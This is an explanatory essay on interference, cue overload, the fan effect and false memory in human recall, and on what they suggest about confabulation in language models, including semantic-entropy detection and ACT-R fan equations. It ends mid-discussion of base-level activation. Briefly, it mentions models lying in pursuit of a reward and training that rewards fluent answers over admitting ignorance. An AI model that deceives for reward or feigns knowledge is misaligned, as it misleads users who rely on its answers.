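# Interference, the fan effect and false recall in human memory, and what they explain about confabulation in language models

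## What do interference, false memory and confabulation mean, in people and in language models?

Interference is the loss of access to a memory, or an error in recalling it, caused by other memories rather than by the passage of time alone. Someone who moves house and then writes the old postcode on a form shows proactive interference, in which earlier learning impairs the recall of later learning. If a year later the new postcode makes the old one hard to remember, that is retroactive interference, in which later learning impairs the recall of earlier learning. A false memory is a memory of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Confabulation was originally a clinical term for false statements that patients make while believing they are remembering. Writers on artificial intelligence now also use it for the confident-sounding false statements produced by language models,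 the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Using the same word for people and language models hints at a common cause. A language model stores an enormous number of facts in a single set of numbers. If those facts interfere with one another, more than a century of research on human forgetting might help predict where models make mistakes.

### Remembering, and failing to

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (taking something in), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (getting it back). A failure at any stage looks much the same from the outside. A person who cannot name the capital of Australia may never have learned it, may have lost it, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it.

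A better cue can sometimes distinguish a memory that is lost from one that is only hard to retrieve. A cue is anything that prompts retrieval, such as a word, a name or a question. If "it starts with C" brings back "Canberra", the memory was probably still there. Relearning gives subtler evidence. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, with himself as the only subject, and measured how much less work it took to relearn a list he had forgotten. Any reduction means that some memory of the list survived. Proving that a memory is gone is much harder, because an untried cue might still retrieve it.

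Results also depend on whether the test measures recall or recognition. In recall, people produce the material themselves. In recognition, they see an item and judge whether they studied it. Suppose someone studies 20 words, sees them mixed with 20 new ones, and says they studied 16 of the old words and 5 of the new. The hit rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The hit rate alone means little, since a person who says yes to every word scores 100%. Research on false memory relies heavily on the false-alarm rate and on which unstudied items produce false alarms.

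### How a language model comes to state a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network continues "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" with "San Francisco" because training adjusted its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until continuations like that one became likely. It has no table of facts in which to look up the city.

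A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes each layer as adding something to the vector, so that the vector at the last token of "Michael Jordan" can represent the person and carry facts about him. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, which lets the model combine "Jordan" with "Michael". The feed-forward part, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time.

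Most accounts place the facts in the feed-forward part. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains this step using the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. One matrix, W₁, expands the vector x into a larger set of units, some of which respond to the bridge. A filter, σ, lets strong responses through and holds back weak or accidental ones. A second matrix, W₂, converts what gets through into an addition to the vector that carries the associated facts. The layer therefore adds W₂σ(W₁x) to x. The weak accidental responses that the filter holds back are what one would expect if facts overlapped in storage.

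The claim that feed-forward layers are the main store of facts is a fair first approximation, though probably a worse one for some models than for others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points to experiments in which researchers intervened on parts of a running network, and concludes that the feed-forward layers are the main place where information about a subject gets added. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, early attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which a one-layer network with attention and no feed-forward part returns the right attribute for a subject. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed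 and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states its objection in its title. Interference, however, depends on whether many facts share the same weights, wherever those weights are.

### Facts in the weights and text in the prompt

A model can draw a fact from its weights or from its prompt. Training puts facts into the weights, and they stay there from one conversation to the next because ordinary use doesn't change the weights. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it: the question, any documents, and the conversation so far. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a comparison of model errors with human psychopathology, notes that newer chatbots can also keep some details about a user between sessions, but as explicit notes that the user controls.

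Engineers use this difference in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up relevant documents and the model composes its answer from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* points out that this leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning (further training on new material) alters them.

The distinction matters for anyone giving a model a human memory test. An experimenter who reads 15 words to a person and then asks for them back is testing what the person retained. If the experimenter pastes the same words into a prompt, the model can attend to all of them at each step, so the test is closer to an open-book exam. A model that reports a word that was not on the list has made an error about text that is still available to it, so the error isn't a case of forgetting.

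Testing what a model has stored in its weights takes more work, because the experimenter has to train the model on some facts, ask about them with no supporting text, train it on further facts and ask again. Most behavioural comparisons with human memory have used the prompt, and their results do not necessarily apply to the weights. A model might recall a long list in the prompt without error and still confuse two minor politicians who appeared only in its training data. The reverse could also happen. Some experiments involve both sources, as when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, and a wrong answer could then come from either.

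### From Korsakoff's patients to chatbots

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who made false statements they believed were accurate, and called these statements "pseudo-reminiscences". *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011) reports that later writers, including Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin, called the phenomenon confabulation. In a history of the concept, the psychiatrist Germán Berríos found that from the start it covered both untrue statements by people with damaged memories and fantastic stories that psychotic people with intact memories told with conviction.

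The popular explanation was that patients were filling gaps. Berríos objected that if patients know they are covering up a gap, what they do is hard to distinguish from lying, and if they do not know, it is odd to credit them with a purpose. Most later definitions stress sincerity instead. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues quote the psychologist Morris Moscovitch's phrase "honest lie". Whether a confabulation must be false is also disputed, and *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that it can happen to be true.

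Researchers applied the word "confabulation" to neural networks decades before they built large language models. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described networks that store an item by adjusting the connections among simple units until a particular pattern of activity becomes stable. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so no memory is stored in a single place. A genuine memory is a pattern that is stable because the network adjusted to it when it occurred before, whereas a confabulation is stable only because of adjustments made for several other patterns. The two may be indistinguishable from within the network.

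Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Because its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, it also shifts towards the conclusion that gorillas like onions. This is usually welcome, and people call it generalisation. When the task is to keep unrelated items separate, the same effect does harm, and Hinton and colleagues call it interference. Their account gives confabulation a definite cause, which most later uses of the word do not. However, it is a claim about networks that settle into stable states, whereas a present-day language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers.

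Hinton has stood by the comparison, saying of model confabulations in one talk that "they are exactly what people do". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of neural networks, transcribed the talk in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* and replied that many different mechanisms can produce the same error.

### Hallucination or confabulation?

The more common word for a model's false statements is "hallucination". In machine learning it first meant filling in ungrounded detail, sometimes on purpose. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation" because it means making things up without recognising the error, though they concede that the word is less familiar and less vivid.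 They also liken language models to a left brain hemisphere working without its right, a metaphor that does not explain how networks store facts. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also prefers "confabulation" and proposes distinguishing ordinary from delusional confabulation.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards agency, uses "confabulation" broadly, for any erroneous or false content that a system presents confidently, including output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. This definition suits a catalogue of risks but is awkward for a study of memory, because it groups a fact wrongly recalled from the weights with a document misread in the prompt.

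By contrast, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D on the next. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

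Their test follows from the definition. They ask a model the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each meaning. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is log 2, about 0.69, and more disagreement raises it further. Over 30 combinations of model and task, this score ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that also counted differences in wording and 50% for guessing. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old. The questions came without supporting text, so for factual questions the method tests what the model has stored in its weights.

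The narrow definition, though, excludes some errors that interference could cause. Two stored facts of nearly equal strength might well produce answers that change from run to run. But if one fact is much stronger, the model could give the same wrong birthplace in ten answers out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues would not call that a confabulation, and their score would not detect it, yet interference could cause it just as easily. A comparison with people needs the wider sense of confabulation, a false statement produced as if it were remembered or known, without intent to deceive.

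### The argument from human memory to networks

The case for explaining model errors by way of human ones rests on three premises.

1. *Human memory errors come from competition among stored items.* The weak point is that some of them may not: Lorente-Rovira and colleagues trace healthy people's false memories mainly to normal processes at encoding, and patients' confabulations to faulty retrieval after brain damage.

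2. *Networks store facts in overlapping form.* The usual name for this is superposition, the storage of more features or facts than there are dimensions by means of directions that overlap, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a non-linear filter can suppress the resulting interference when few features are active at once, and that the features of a trained network are usually unknown.

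3. *Overlapping storage produces the same errors whatever the store is made of, so networks should err in the ways that people do.* Similar errors can have different causes, however, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reports a common rival explanation, that training rewards a model for a fluent answer over an admission that it does not know.

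## How do earlier and later learning disrupt each other in human memory?

Most of the evidence that memories compete comes from experiments in which people learn two lists of word pairs, with the same first words in both lists. Someone learns that "knee" goes with "bone", later learns that "knee" goes with "bend", and then sees "knee" alone and tries to recall one of the two responses. Psychologists call this the A-B, A-C design, where A is the cue and B and C are the responses.

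### How the design works

Suppose each list has ten pairs. To measure retroactive interference, an experimenter has one group learn the A-B list and then the A-C list. A control group learns the A-B list and rests while the first group learns A-C. The experimenter then asks both groups for the B words. If the control group recalls eight on average and the experimental group recalls five, learning the later list has reduced recall by three words.

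Experimenters can use the same lists to measure proactive interference by asking for the C words instead. The control group rests first and then learns only A-C. If it recalls eight C words and the group that learned both lists recalls six, learning the earlier list has reduced recall by two words. Both comparisons assume that the groups learned the tested list equally well and waited equally long for the test, so experimenters often train everyone to a fixed standard, such as one perfect run through the list.

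The amount of interference an experiment measures depends on its control group. Comparison with a group that rests captures everything the extra learning did, including any general effect of mental work. If the control group instead learns a second list of unrelated pairs, the comparison isolates the effect of reusing the cues. The two baselines differ because learning unrelated material also somewhat impairs memory. MacLeod's history of the field, *Interference theory*, cites a 1964 experiment by McGovern in which people remembered a first list less well after learning an unrelated second list than after learning no second list.

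### Early evidence that activity causes forgetting

In one of the earliest experiments on interference, in 1893, John Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card. He then moved the piles and had people sort the same pack again. They took considerably longer, and often put a card where its old pile had been. Sorting a second pack with different words or pictures took almost no extra time, so tiredness wasn't the cause. Psychologists now call this effect of earlier learning on later learning proactive interference.

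Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker demonstrated retroactive interference in 1900, using pairs of nonsense syllables. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting* (Wixted, 2004) describes one of their experiments, in which people studied six pairs and then a second list, either 17 seconds or 6 minutes later. When they tried to recall the first list an hour and a half afterwards, the second list had impaired their memory only if the gap between the lists was 17 seconds. Müller and Pilzecker concluded that a new memory needs time to settle, a process they called consolidation, and that mental effort in the meantime weakens it. In other experiments, a task that didn't involve syllables, describing three landscape paintings, also impaired memory for the list.

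In 1924, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach tested whether unused memories simply fade with time, as many psychologists believed. They had two students live in the laboratory, learn lists of nonsense syllables, and recall them after periods of sleep or waking. If time alone caused forgetting, the students would have forgotten as much asleep as awake, but they forgot far less asleep. The sample was small, though later sleep studies have had similar results. This is evidence against decay as the whole explanation of forgetting, but it doesn't show whether being awake causes forgetting by adding competing memories or by disturbing memories that are not yet stable.

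### Response competition and unlearning

In 1932 John McGeoch argued that time itself no more causes forgetting than it causes the physical effects of ageing, and that forgetting depends on what happens in that time. *Interference and Forgetting* summarises his theory as one of competition, in which experience attaches several responses to the same cue and retrieving one blocks the others. McGeoch also thought that people forget when the test lacks cues present during learning, including the surroundings.

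Melton and Irwin (1940) varied how many times people practised a second list, then counted intrusions, in which people gave an item from the second list when trying to recall the first. With more practice, people forgot more of the first list but made fewer intrusions. Intrusions also made up only a small part of the total loss, as Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*. If competition between the lists were the only cause of forgetting, people who failed to recall an item from the first list should often have given one from the second instead. Melton and Irwin concluded that a second process was at work, which they first called "Factor X" and then identified as unlearning. While learning the new list, people think of the old responses and find that they are now wrong, which weakens those responses.

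Their inference is uncertain because a person who has practised the second list thoroughly may also know well which items belong to it, and may stay silent instead of giving a wrong answer. Benton Underwood suggested in 1945 that people need to tell the lists apart in this way, and that interference grows as they become less able to do so.

Briggs (1954) tried to track the old responses directly by showing people a cue at intervals during A-C learning and asking for the first response that came to mind. People gradually gave fewer B responses and more C responses, but this could happen without any change to B. Suppose the chance that a response comes to mind first equals its share of the total strength of all the responses attached to the cue. If B's strength stays at 1, B comes first every time when it has no rival, half the time against a C of strength 1, and a quarter of the time against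 a C of strength 3.

Barnes and Underwood (1959) therefore removed the need to choose by giving people the cues at different points in A-C learning and asking for both responses, with no time limit. As training went on, people recalled more of the C words and fewer of the B words. This became the main evidence for unlearning, although Barnes and Underwood compared the loss to extinction in animals, where a response becomes less likely without being forgotten.

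Competition can explain even this result. Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988) built a computer model of memory search in which practising the A-C pairs strengthens the links between the cue and the C words. MacLeod reports that in its simulations, recall of C rose and recall of B fell, as Barnes and Underwood had observed. Intuitively, someone who searches memory with a cue may keep finding C and give up before reaching B. The model is also consistent with Martin's (1971) finding that whether people recalled B for a given cue was independent of whether they recalled C, although the simplest version of competition predicts that people who recall one would be less likely to recall the other.

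The basic effect, at least, is solid. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* describes recent A-B, A-C experiments with arbitrary word pairs, in which people recalled less of the first list the more they practised the second, even when they had already practised the first until they got every pair right.

### Is the first list erased or only out of reach?

Unlearning in the strict sense would mean that the link from A to B is gone. One way to test this is to wait and see whether B responses return. Pavlov had found that an animal's extinguished response could return after a rest, which he called spontaneous recovery. Something similar happens with word lists: in Briggs's experiment, B responses became more common again some time after A-C learning had ended.

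Underwood (1948) found that people who had learned two lists recalled the second better after five hours, but recalled both equally well after two days. Koppenaal (1963) tested people at seven delays between one minute and one week, and found that the first list was at a disadvantage only at delays shorter than 24 hours.

People can come to recall the two lists equally well without any recovery of the first, if the second fades faster. Underwood's experiment gives better evidence of recovery, because between five hours and two days people forgot part of the second list but none of the first. Ordinary forgetting should have reduced recall of the first list over that time, so some of its B words had probably become easier to recall.

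Recognition tests provide another check because they show people the response, which removes most of the difficulty of finding it in memory. In 1914 Rosa Heine, who worked in Müller's laboratory, found strong retroactive interference when people recalled nonsense syllables and none when they recognised them. Postman and Keppel (1977) found the same contrast for proactive interference, which built up over successive lists only in recall tests.

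This rules out wholesale erasure of the items, but a person could recognise "bone" from the first list and still have lost its link to "knee". Wickelgren (1974) tested memory for such links by showing people two words and asking whether they had appeared together earlier or in different pairs. People did worse on an A-B pair if they had also seen an A-C pair, even though both words were in front of them. Peixotto (1947) also found retroactive interference in recognition. Interference can therefore affect memory for a link as well as the search for a word.

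On balance, most of the forgotten first list is still in memory but can't be retrieved. Slamecka (1966) concluded from his experiments that people do not unlearn old associations when they learn new ones. Wixted counts this among the findings that made the classic theory untenable. But MacLeod still sees substantial evidence for unlearning, "perhaps in the form of extinction". If unlearning means only that a response becomes less likely, the two views are similar.

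### How earlier lists add up

For decades, most researchers thought that later learning disrupted memory more than earlier learning did. Underwood changed their minds in 1957 by comparing published experiments. Participants, usually college students, had studied a list until they could recall it perfectly once, then tried to recall it a day later. In some experiments they had forgotten about 20% of it, and in others nearly 80%, although the materials were similar.

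Underwood found that the number of lists people had already learned in the laboratory explained nearly all of the variation in how much they forgot. According to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, people recalled 70–80% of a list when it was the only one they had learned, and about 20% when they had learned twenty others before it. Ebbinghaus had reported that he forgot very quickly, but he had memorised vast numbers of lists. Underwood estimated that such studies had overstated the normal rate of forgetting perhaps threefold.

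He also argued that proactive interference causes most forgetting outside the laboratory, because people have had a lifetime to learn competing material beforehand and only a day to meet more afterward. His later work undermined this claim. He and Leo Postman compared how fast people forgot three-letter words such as "age" and "him" with how fast they forgot letter strings such as "ati" and "han". The words already had many associations, so people should have forgotten them faster, but over a week they forgot both at the same rate.

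Underwood and Ekstrand (1966, 1967) then spread the earlier learning over four days instead of one session, and found no proactive interference. Underwood's 1957 comparison included only experiments in which people did the earlier learning in one session. Most everyday learning is spread out, so the comparison established how strong proactive interference can be but not its usual strength.

### Release from interference, and overloaded cues

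Proactive interference can also build up within a minute or two. Peterson and Peterson (1959) read people three consonants and had them count backwards to prevent rehearsal. Recall was almost perfect after 3 seconds and below 10% after 18. Keppel and Underwood (1962) later examined the first few trials separately and found that a single earlier item was enough to impair recall severely. Averaging over many trials had hidden this build-up and made the forgetting look like rapid decay.

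Delos Wickens and colleagues then found a way to undo this interference. In their standard procedure, people try to remember three new fruits on each of three trials, and do worse each time. On the fourth trial, some get three more fruits and others get three animals. Those who get animals recall them much better. Wickens called this release from proactive interference. The release was large when the meaning of the words changed, but usually small when something like their length changed.

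Olga and Michael Watkins (1975) explained the build-up by cue overload, the principle that a cue becomes less effective as the number of items it covers grows. By the fourth trial, "fruit" covers twelve recently studied words, whereas "animal" covers only three. The same principle applies to the A-B, A-C design, where the cue first covers one response and then two. (It is also closely related to the fan effect, in which people are slower to recognise a fact about something the more facts they know about it.)

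An experiment by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) supports this explanation. People studied the names of three games on each of four trials. The games were outdoor games on the first three trials and indoor games on the fourth, but people did not benefit from the change unless someone pointed it out. Telling them before they studied the fourth set produced a release, which might only mean that they had paid closer attention. Telling them after they had studied it also produced a release. That hint came too late to affect how they took in the words, so it must have helped them find words they had already stored.

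Cue overload explains why adding items to a cue impairs recall, but because it treats all the items alike, it does not explain why a newly learned list has an advantage over an old one, or why the advantage disappears within days. Most models explain this by adding a context, such as the person's surroundings and state of mind, that drifts over time. Soon after A-C learning, the context still resembles the one in which the person learned the C words, so it acts as an extra cue for C. Days later, it resembles neither learning session closely, so B and C compete on more equal terms.

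### Does remembering one thing suppress another?

Competition and cue overload both leave the memory that isn't recalled unchanged. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork (1994) proposed that retrieving one memory changes the memories that compete with it. In their design, people study pairs of a category and a member, such as "fruit–orange" or "metal–silver". They then practise retrieving some members of some categories from the first letters, as in "metal–ir__" for "iron". Finally, they try to recall everything they studied.

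Practising some words in a category improves recall of those words but impairs recall of the others. In a later experiment by Goodmon and Anderson (2011), people recalled 81% of the practised words, 68% of the words from categories they had not practised, and only 55% of the unpractised words from practised categories. This impairment, here the 13-percentage-point difference between the last two figures, is called retrieval-induced forgetting.

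Competition offers a simple explanation, which is that "iron" has become stronger and so interferes with recall of "silver". Supporters of inhibition reply that "silver" came to mind during practice as a wrong answer, and that the brain suppressed it so that "iron" could be recalled. Two findings are good evidence for their view. Studying "metal–iron" again, without having to retrieve "iron", strengthens "iron" but has generally not harmed recall of "silver". People also forget related words even after trying to complete an impossible item, such as a fruit beginning with "wu", when there is no right answer to strengthen.

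Explanations other than inhibition could also account for the effect. Practising words in a jumbled order may disrupt the way a person had planned to recall them, and the effect is smaller when people practise words in the order they studied them. Models that separate a word's own strength from its link to the context may also explain why retrieval and restudy have different effects. MacLeod, who has argued against inhibition elsewhere, notes that critics do not regard the evidence for it as definitive.

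Inhibition might nonetheless contribute to the results from word lists. In many of those experiments, people learned by anticipation, seeing each cue and trying to produce the response before it appeared. Learning A-C this way involves repeatedly retrieving C while B comes to mind as a wrong answer, which should suppress B. If the suppression wears off, inhibition could also explain spontaneous recovery. It explains much less about proactive interference, because people learning A-B have not yet learned C and so cannot suppress it.

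### Disrupted consolidation

Wixted argues that A-B, A-C experiments study a kind of interference that matters little outside the laboratory. In daily life, people rarely learn a new answer to an old cue within the hour. He thinks most everyday forgetting happens the way Müller and Pilzecker described, when mental effort and forming new memories, on any subject, disturb recent memories that have not yet consolidated.

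He bases part of his case on how the rate of forgetting changes over time. If memories never became more resistant to forgetting, recall might follow an exponential curve, R(t) = ae^(−bt), where R(t) is the share remembered after time t, and a and b are constants. A person whose recall fell from 80% to 40% in one hour would then lose half of what remained in the next, leaving 20%. A power curve, R(t) = at^(−b), fits measured forgetting considerably better. With a at 80% and b at 1, recall is 80% after one hour, 40% after two, about 27% after three and 20% after four. The share lost each hour falls from a half to a third to a quarter, as it would if the surviving memories were becoming more resistant. The curve doesn't prove that they are, because it would look much the same if some memories were fragile and others durable from the start.

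More direct evidence comes from varying when the disturbance occurs. In 1925 Ernest Skaggs had people learn nonsense syllables and then do algebra problems at different points in an otherwise quiet six-minute wait. Algebra generally harmed memory for the syllables more when it came early, though not for everyone. Robinson (1920) had found no effect of timing, but the people in his experiment read newspapers for the rest of the wait, so their minds were never at rest.

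People who drink alcohol after studying a list often remember it better than people who stay sober, although they remember little of what they study while drunk. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, have the same effect. Wixted proposes that these drugs protect recent memories by limiting the formation of new ones that would disrupt them. Sleep would help in the same way.

Sleep may do more than keep new experiences from interfering with memory. *The role of sleep for memory consolidation* describes an experiment by Ellenbogen and colleagues in which people learned A-B pairs and were tested 12 hours later, after either a night's sleep or a day awake. Some of them learned competing A-C pairs just before the test. Sleep helped these people more than it helped those who learned only the A-B pairs. If sleep only kept new experiences away, the A-C pairs should have disrupted memory just as much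 in people who had slept as in those who had stayed awake.

The evidence on timing from longer experiments is weaker. When people learn a competing list during a wait of several days, consolidation predicts the most harm if the list comes at the start, while competition predicts the most harm if it comes just before the test. Sisson (1939) found both effects, with the best recall when the competing list came halfway through a 48-hour wait. Wixted found the same pattern when he reanalysed other old experiments, but several had only seven to twenty people in each group. Results over short periods are also uneven. In *When Learning Disturbs Memory*, learning a second set of German–Japanese word pairs reduced memory for the first by up to 20%. The second set did the most harm in the first 3 minutes for about 40% of participants, but between 6 and 12 minutes for about 25%.

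Disrupted consolidation cannot be the only mechanism. It affects only earlier learning, so it cannot explain how old learning impairs new learning. It also cannot explain why a hint at the time of the test can reduce interference. Yonelinas and colleagues (2019) reject this mechanism altogether and attribute most forgetting to interference between contexts. Skaggs's 1933 argument for two processes is more plausible. Mental effort soon after learning weakens a memory, and similar material makes it harder to find later.

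### What similarity does

New material disrupts memory for earlier material more when the two are similar. Müller and Pilzecker thought similarity made no difference, but other researchers showed over the next few decades that it did. Robinson gave 15 people three minutes to study a set of four-digit numbers, followed by three minutes of another activity. They remembered the first set considerably less well after studying more numbers than after multiplying numbers, reading prose, or studying consonants or poetry. McGeoch and McDonald (1931) had people learn a list of adjectives and then spend a fixed length of time learning other material. People forgot more of the adjectives when the new material resembled them more closely. Since the delay was constant, neither decay nor a general effect of being busy explains the difference.

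Interference also depends on which parts of the old and new learning are similar. The standard way to cause it is to pair an old cue with an unrelated new response. But when Barnes and Underwood made the new response similar in meaning to the old one, people remembered the old response better than a control group did. Most of the people given similar responses reported linking the cue and both responses together, so that the new response led them to the old one.

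Learning two things in similar surroundings increases the interference between them. Bilodeau and Schlosberg (1951) had people learn two lists either in the same room or in two distinctive rooms, and those who changed rooms recalled the first list better. This would make sense if the place where people learn something is one of the cues that help them recall it.

### Which direction is stronger?

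When people learn two lists equally well and take a test soon afterwards, retroactive interference is usually stronger than proactive interference. Melton and von Lackum (1941) found this with lists that people learned in a fixed order, and McGeoch and Underwood (1943) found a smaller difference with paired words. Over a day or more, retroactive interference shrinks while proactive interference grows.

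Cox and colleagues tested both directions of interference with the same materials. People studied two lists of 32 pairs. Half the pairs in each list had the same cue but a different response in the other list, such as "fruit–juice" and then "fruit–apple". The other half appeared in only one list and served as controls. On an immediate test, the odds of recalling a first-list response were half as high for changed pairs as for control pairs. Among people tested a day later, the odds did not reliably differ.

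Correct recall of the second list showed no reliable interference at either delay, but the odds of wrongly giving a first-list response were about twice as high after a day as on an immediate test. Whether an experimenter finds proactive interference can therefore depend on whether they count correct answers or these intrusions.

An experiment's design can affect proactive interference more than delay does. Learning twenty earlier lists in quick succession can make the interference very strong, and spreading the earlier learning over several days can remove it. It is still unclear whether everyday forgetting comes mostly from earlier or later experiences. Wixted attributes most forgetting to what people do after learning. Osth and Dennis (2015) fitted a mathematical model to recognition memory and attributed most of the interference to experiences from before the experiment.

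A change in what people learn can also improve their memory, rather than disrupt it, if they notice the change. In two further experiments, Cox and colleagues asked some people to identify the changed pairs as they studied the second list and type in the old responses. A day later, these people remembered the old responses better for changed pairs than for control pairs. Recalling the old responses during study also made people more likely to give them by mistake when tested on the new ones, unless they remembered that the pair had changed.

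## Why does knowing many facts about something slow the recall of each one?

The experiments on word lists mostly measured interference by counting what people could no longer recall. Memories can also compete when people know all the material perfectly, and the competition then slows retrieval. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson found that people take longer to recognise a fact about something when they have learned more facts about it. The number of learned facts that share a concept is called the concept's fan, because in a diagram they spread out from it like the ribs of a fan. The delay is called the fan effect and is closely related to cue overload.

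### Anderson's experiment

In Anderson's experiment, described in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (1983), people memorised 26 sentences such as "A hippie is in the park". Each person and each location appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. People then answered questions such as "Who is in the park?", naming everyone there, until they could answer every question perfectly, so they knew all 26 facts before the test began.

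In the test, participants saw one sentence at a time and indicated as quickly as they could whether they had studied it. The unstudied sentences combined people and places from the studied sentences in new ways. If participants had studied "The hippie is in the park" and "The captain is in the cave", the test might include "The hippie is in the cave". Participants could not answer just by recognising the words, so they had to remember which person went with which place.

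ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a tutorial for a computer model that Anderson later developed, gives the average response times in milliseconds:

| Sentences about the location | Studied, 1 about the person | Studied, 2 about the person | Studied, 3 about the person | Unstudied, 1 about the person | Unstudied, 2 about the person | Unstudied, 3 about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,111 | 1,174 | 1,222 | 1,197 | 1,221 | 1,264 |
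| 2 | 1,167 | 1,198 | 1,222 | 1,250 | 1,356 | 1,291 |
| 3 | 1,153 | 1,233 | 1,357 | 1,262 | 1,471 | 1,465 |

People took about a quarter of a second longer to recognise a studied sentence when its person and location each appeared in three sentences than when each appeared in only one. They took about a tenth of a second longer to reject an unstudied sentence than to accept a studied one. The individual averages are noisy and a few go against the overall trend, but the trend is clear.

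For studied sentences, raising the person's fan from one to three added 123 milliseconds on average, and raising the location's fan added 79. Anderson took these effects as evidence that people search memory from both words at once, because someone who searched only from "hippie" would not be slowed by other people in the park. But people who sometimes started from the person and sometimes from the place would also show both effects.

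The effect extends beyond newly learned sentences to faces and to facts people have known for years. Anderson and Paulson taught people to recognise faces made by combining different eyes, mouths, chins and hair, and people took longer to judge a face when its features also appeared in other faces. Lewis and Anderson found retroactive interference with old, secure knowledge. They taught people invented facts about famous figures, such as that Napoleon came from India. The more invented facts people learned about a figure, the longer they took to confirm a true fact they had known for years, such as that George Washington crossed the Delaware.

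### How ACT-R explains the delay

Anderson explains the fan effect with a network in which links connect each concept to the facts that contain it. Reading "hippie" and "park" activates both concepts, and the activation spreads along their links. Each concept can spread only a limited amount of activation, so a concept with more links sends less to each fact. Facts that receive less activation take longer to retrieve.

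ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, expresses this idea in two equations. Leaving out random noise, the activation of a fact is

A = B + Σ W(S − ln fan)

where the sum is over the cues, here the person and the location. B is the strength the fact has gained from practice, W is the weight given to each cue, and S sets the greatest possible strength of the link between a cue and a fact. The time needed to retrieve the fact is

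T = Fe^(−A)

where F is a constant that converts activation into seconds.

Suppose the two cues have equal weights of ½. Then A = B + S − ½ ln(person fan × location fan). Putting this into the second equation makes T proportional to the square root of person fan × location fan. If both fans rise from 1 to 3, activation falls by ln 3, or about 1.1, and retrieval takes three times as long. If only one rises to 3, retrieval takes √3, or about 1.7, times as long.

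People spend most of that second reading the words and pressing a key, so tripling the retrieval time does not triple the whole response time. If tripling it added the 246 milliseconds that Anderson observed, retrieval originally took 123 milliseconds and everything else took 988.

The ACT-R tutorial divides the time differently because the software also links each concept to itself. A concept with one fact has a fan of 2 and a concept with three facts has a fan of 4, so retrieval time only doubles. With B at 0, S at 1.6 and F at 0.63, activation falls from 0.907 to 0.214 and retrieval time rises from 254 to 509 milliseconds. Adding 830 milliseconds for everything else gives total times of 1,084 and 1,339 milliseconds, close to the observed 1,111 and 1,357. The model's typical error over all 18 averages in the table is 49 milliseconds, which is reasonable with only two numbers adjusted to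 the data but large compared with some of the effects the model is meant to explain.

The equations also need an account of how people reject sentences they have not studied. In the tutorial, the model retrieves a studied sentence that shares the person or the location, and rejects the test sentence because the other word does not match. The retrieved sentence receives activation from only one of the two cues, so rejection is slower than acceptance and is affected by the fan. If people instead rejected a sentence whenever a search of fixed length found nothing, the fan would not affect rejection times.

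In 1983 Anderson favoured a different explanation, in which people wait for activation from the two cues to meet at a single fact, give up if it doesn't, and wait longer when the fans are high. He and King had tested this idea by having people learn sentences such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", then say whether a verb and a noun came from the same sentence. People were slower to reject "touched" with "lawyer", and made more errors, than when the two words came from sentences with different subjects. Apparently the shared doctor linked the two words indirectly, and people sometimes mistook this link for a sentence they had learned.

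### Having many facts and rarely meeting a fact

A fact can be slow to come to mind because it has many competitors or because a person has rarely encountered it. The fan measures the competition, and B measures how well established the fact is. ACT-R usually calculates B as ln(Σ t^(−d)), where the sum covers each time the person has encountered the fact, t is how long ago that was, and d, often set at 0.5, determines how fast the memory fades.

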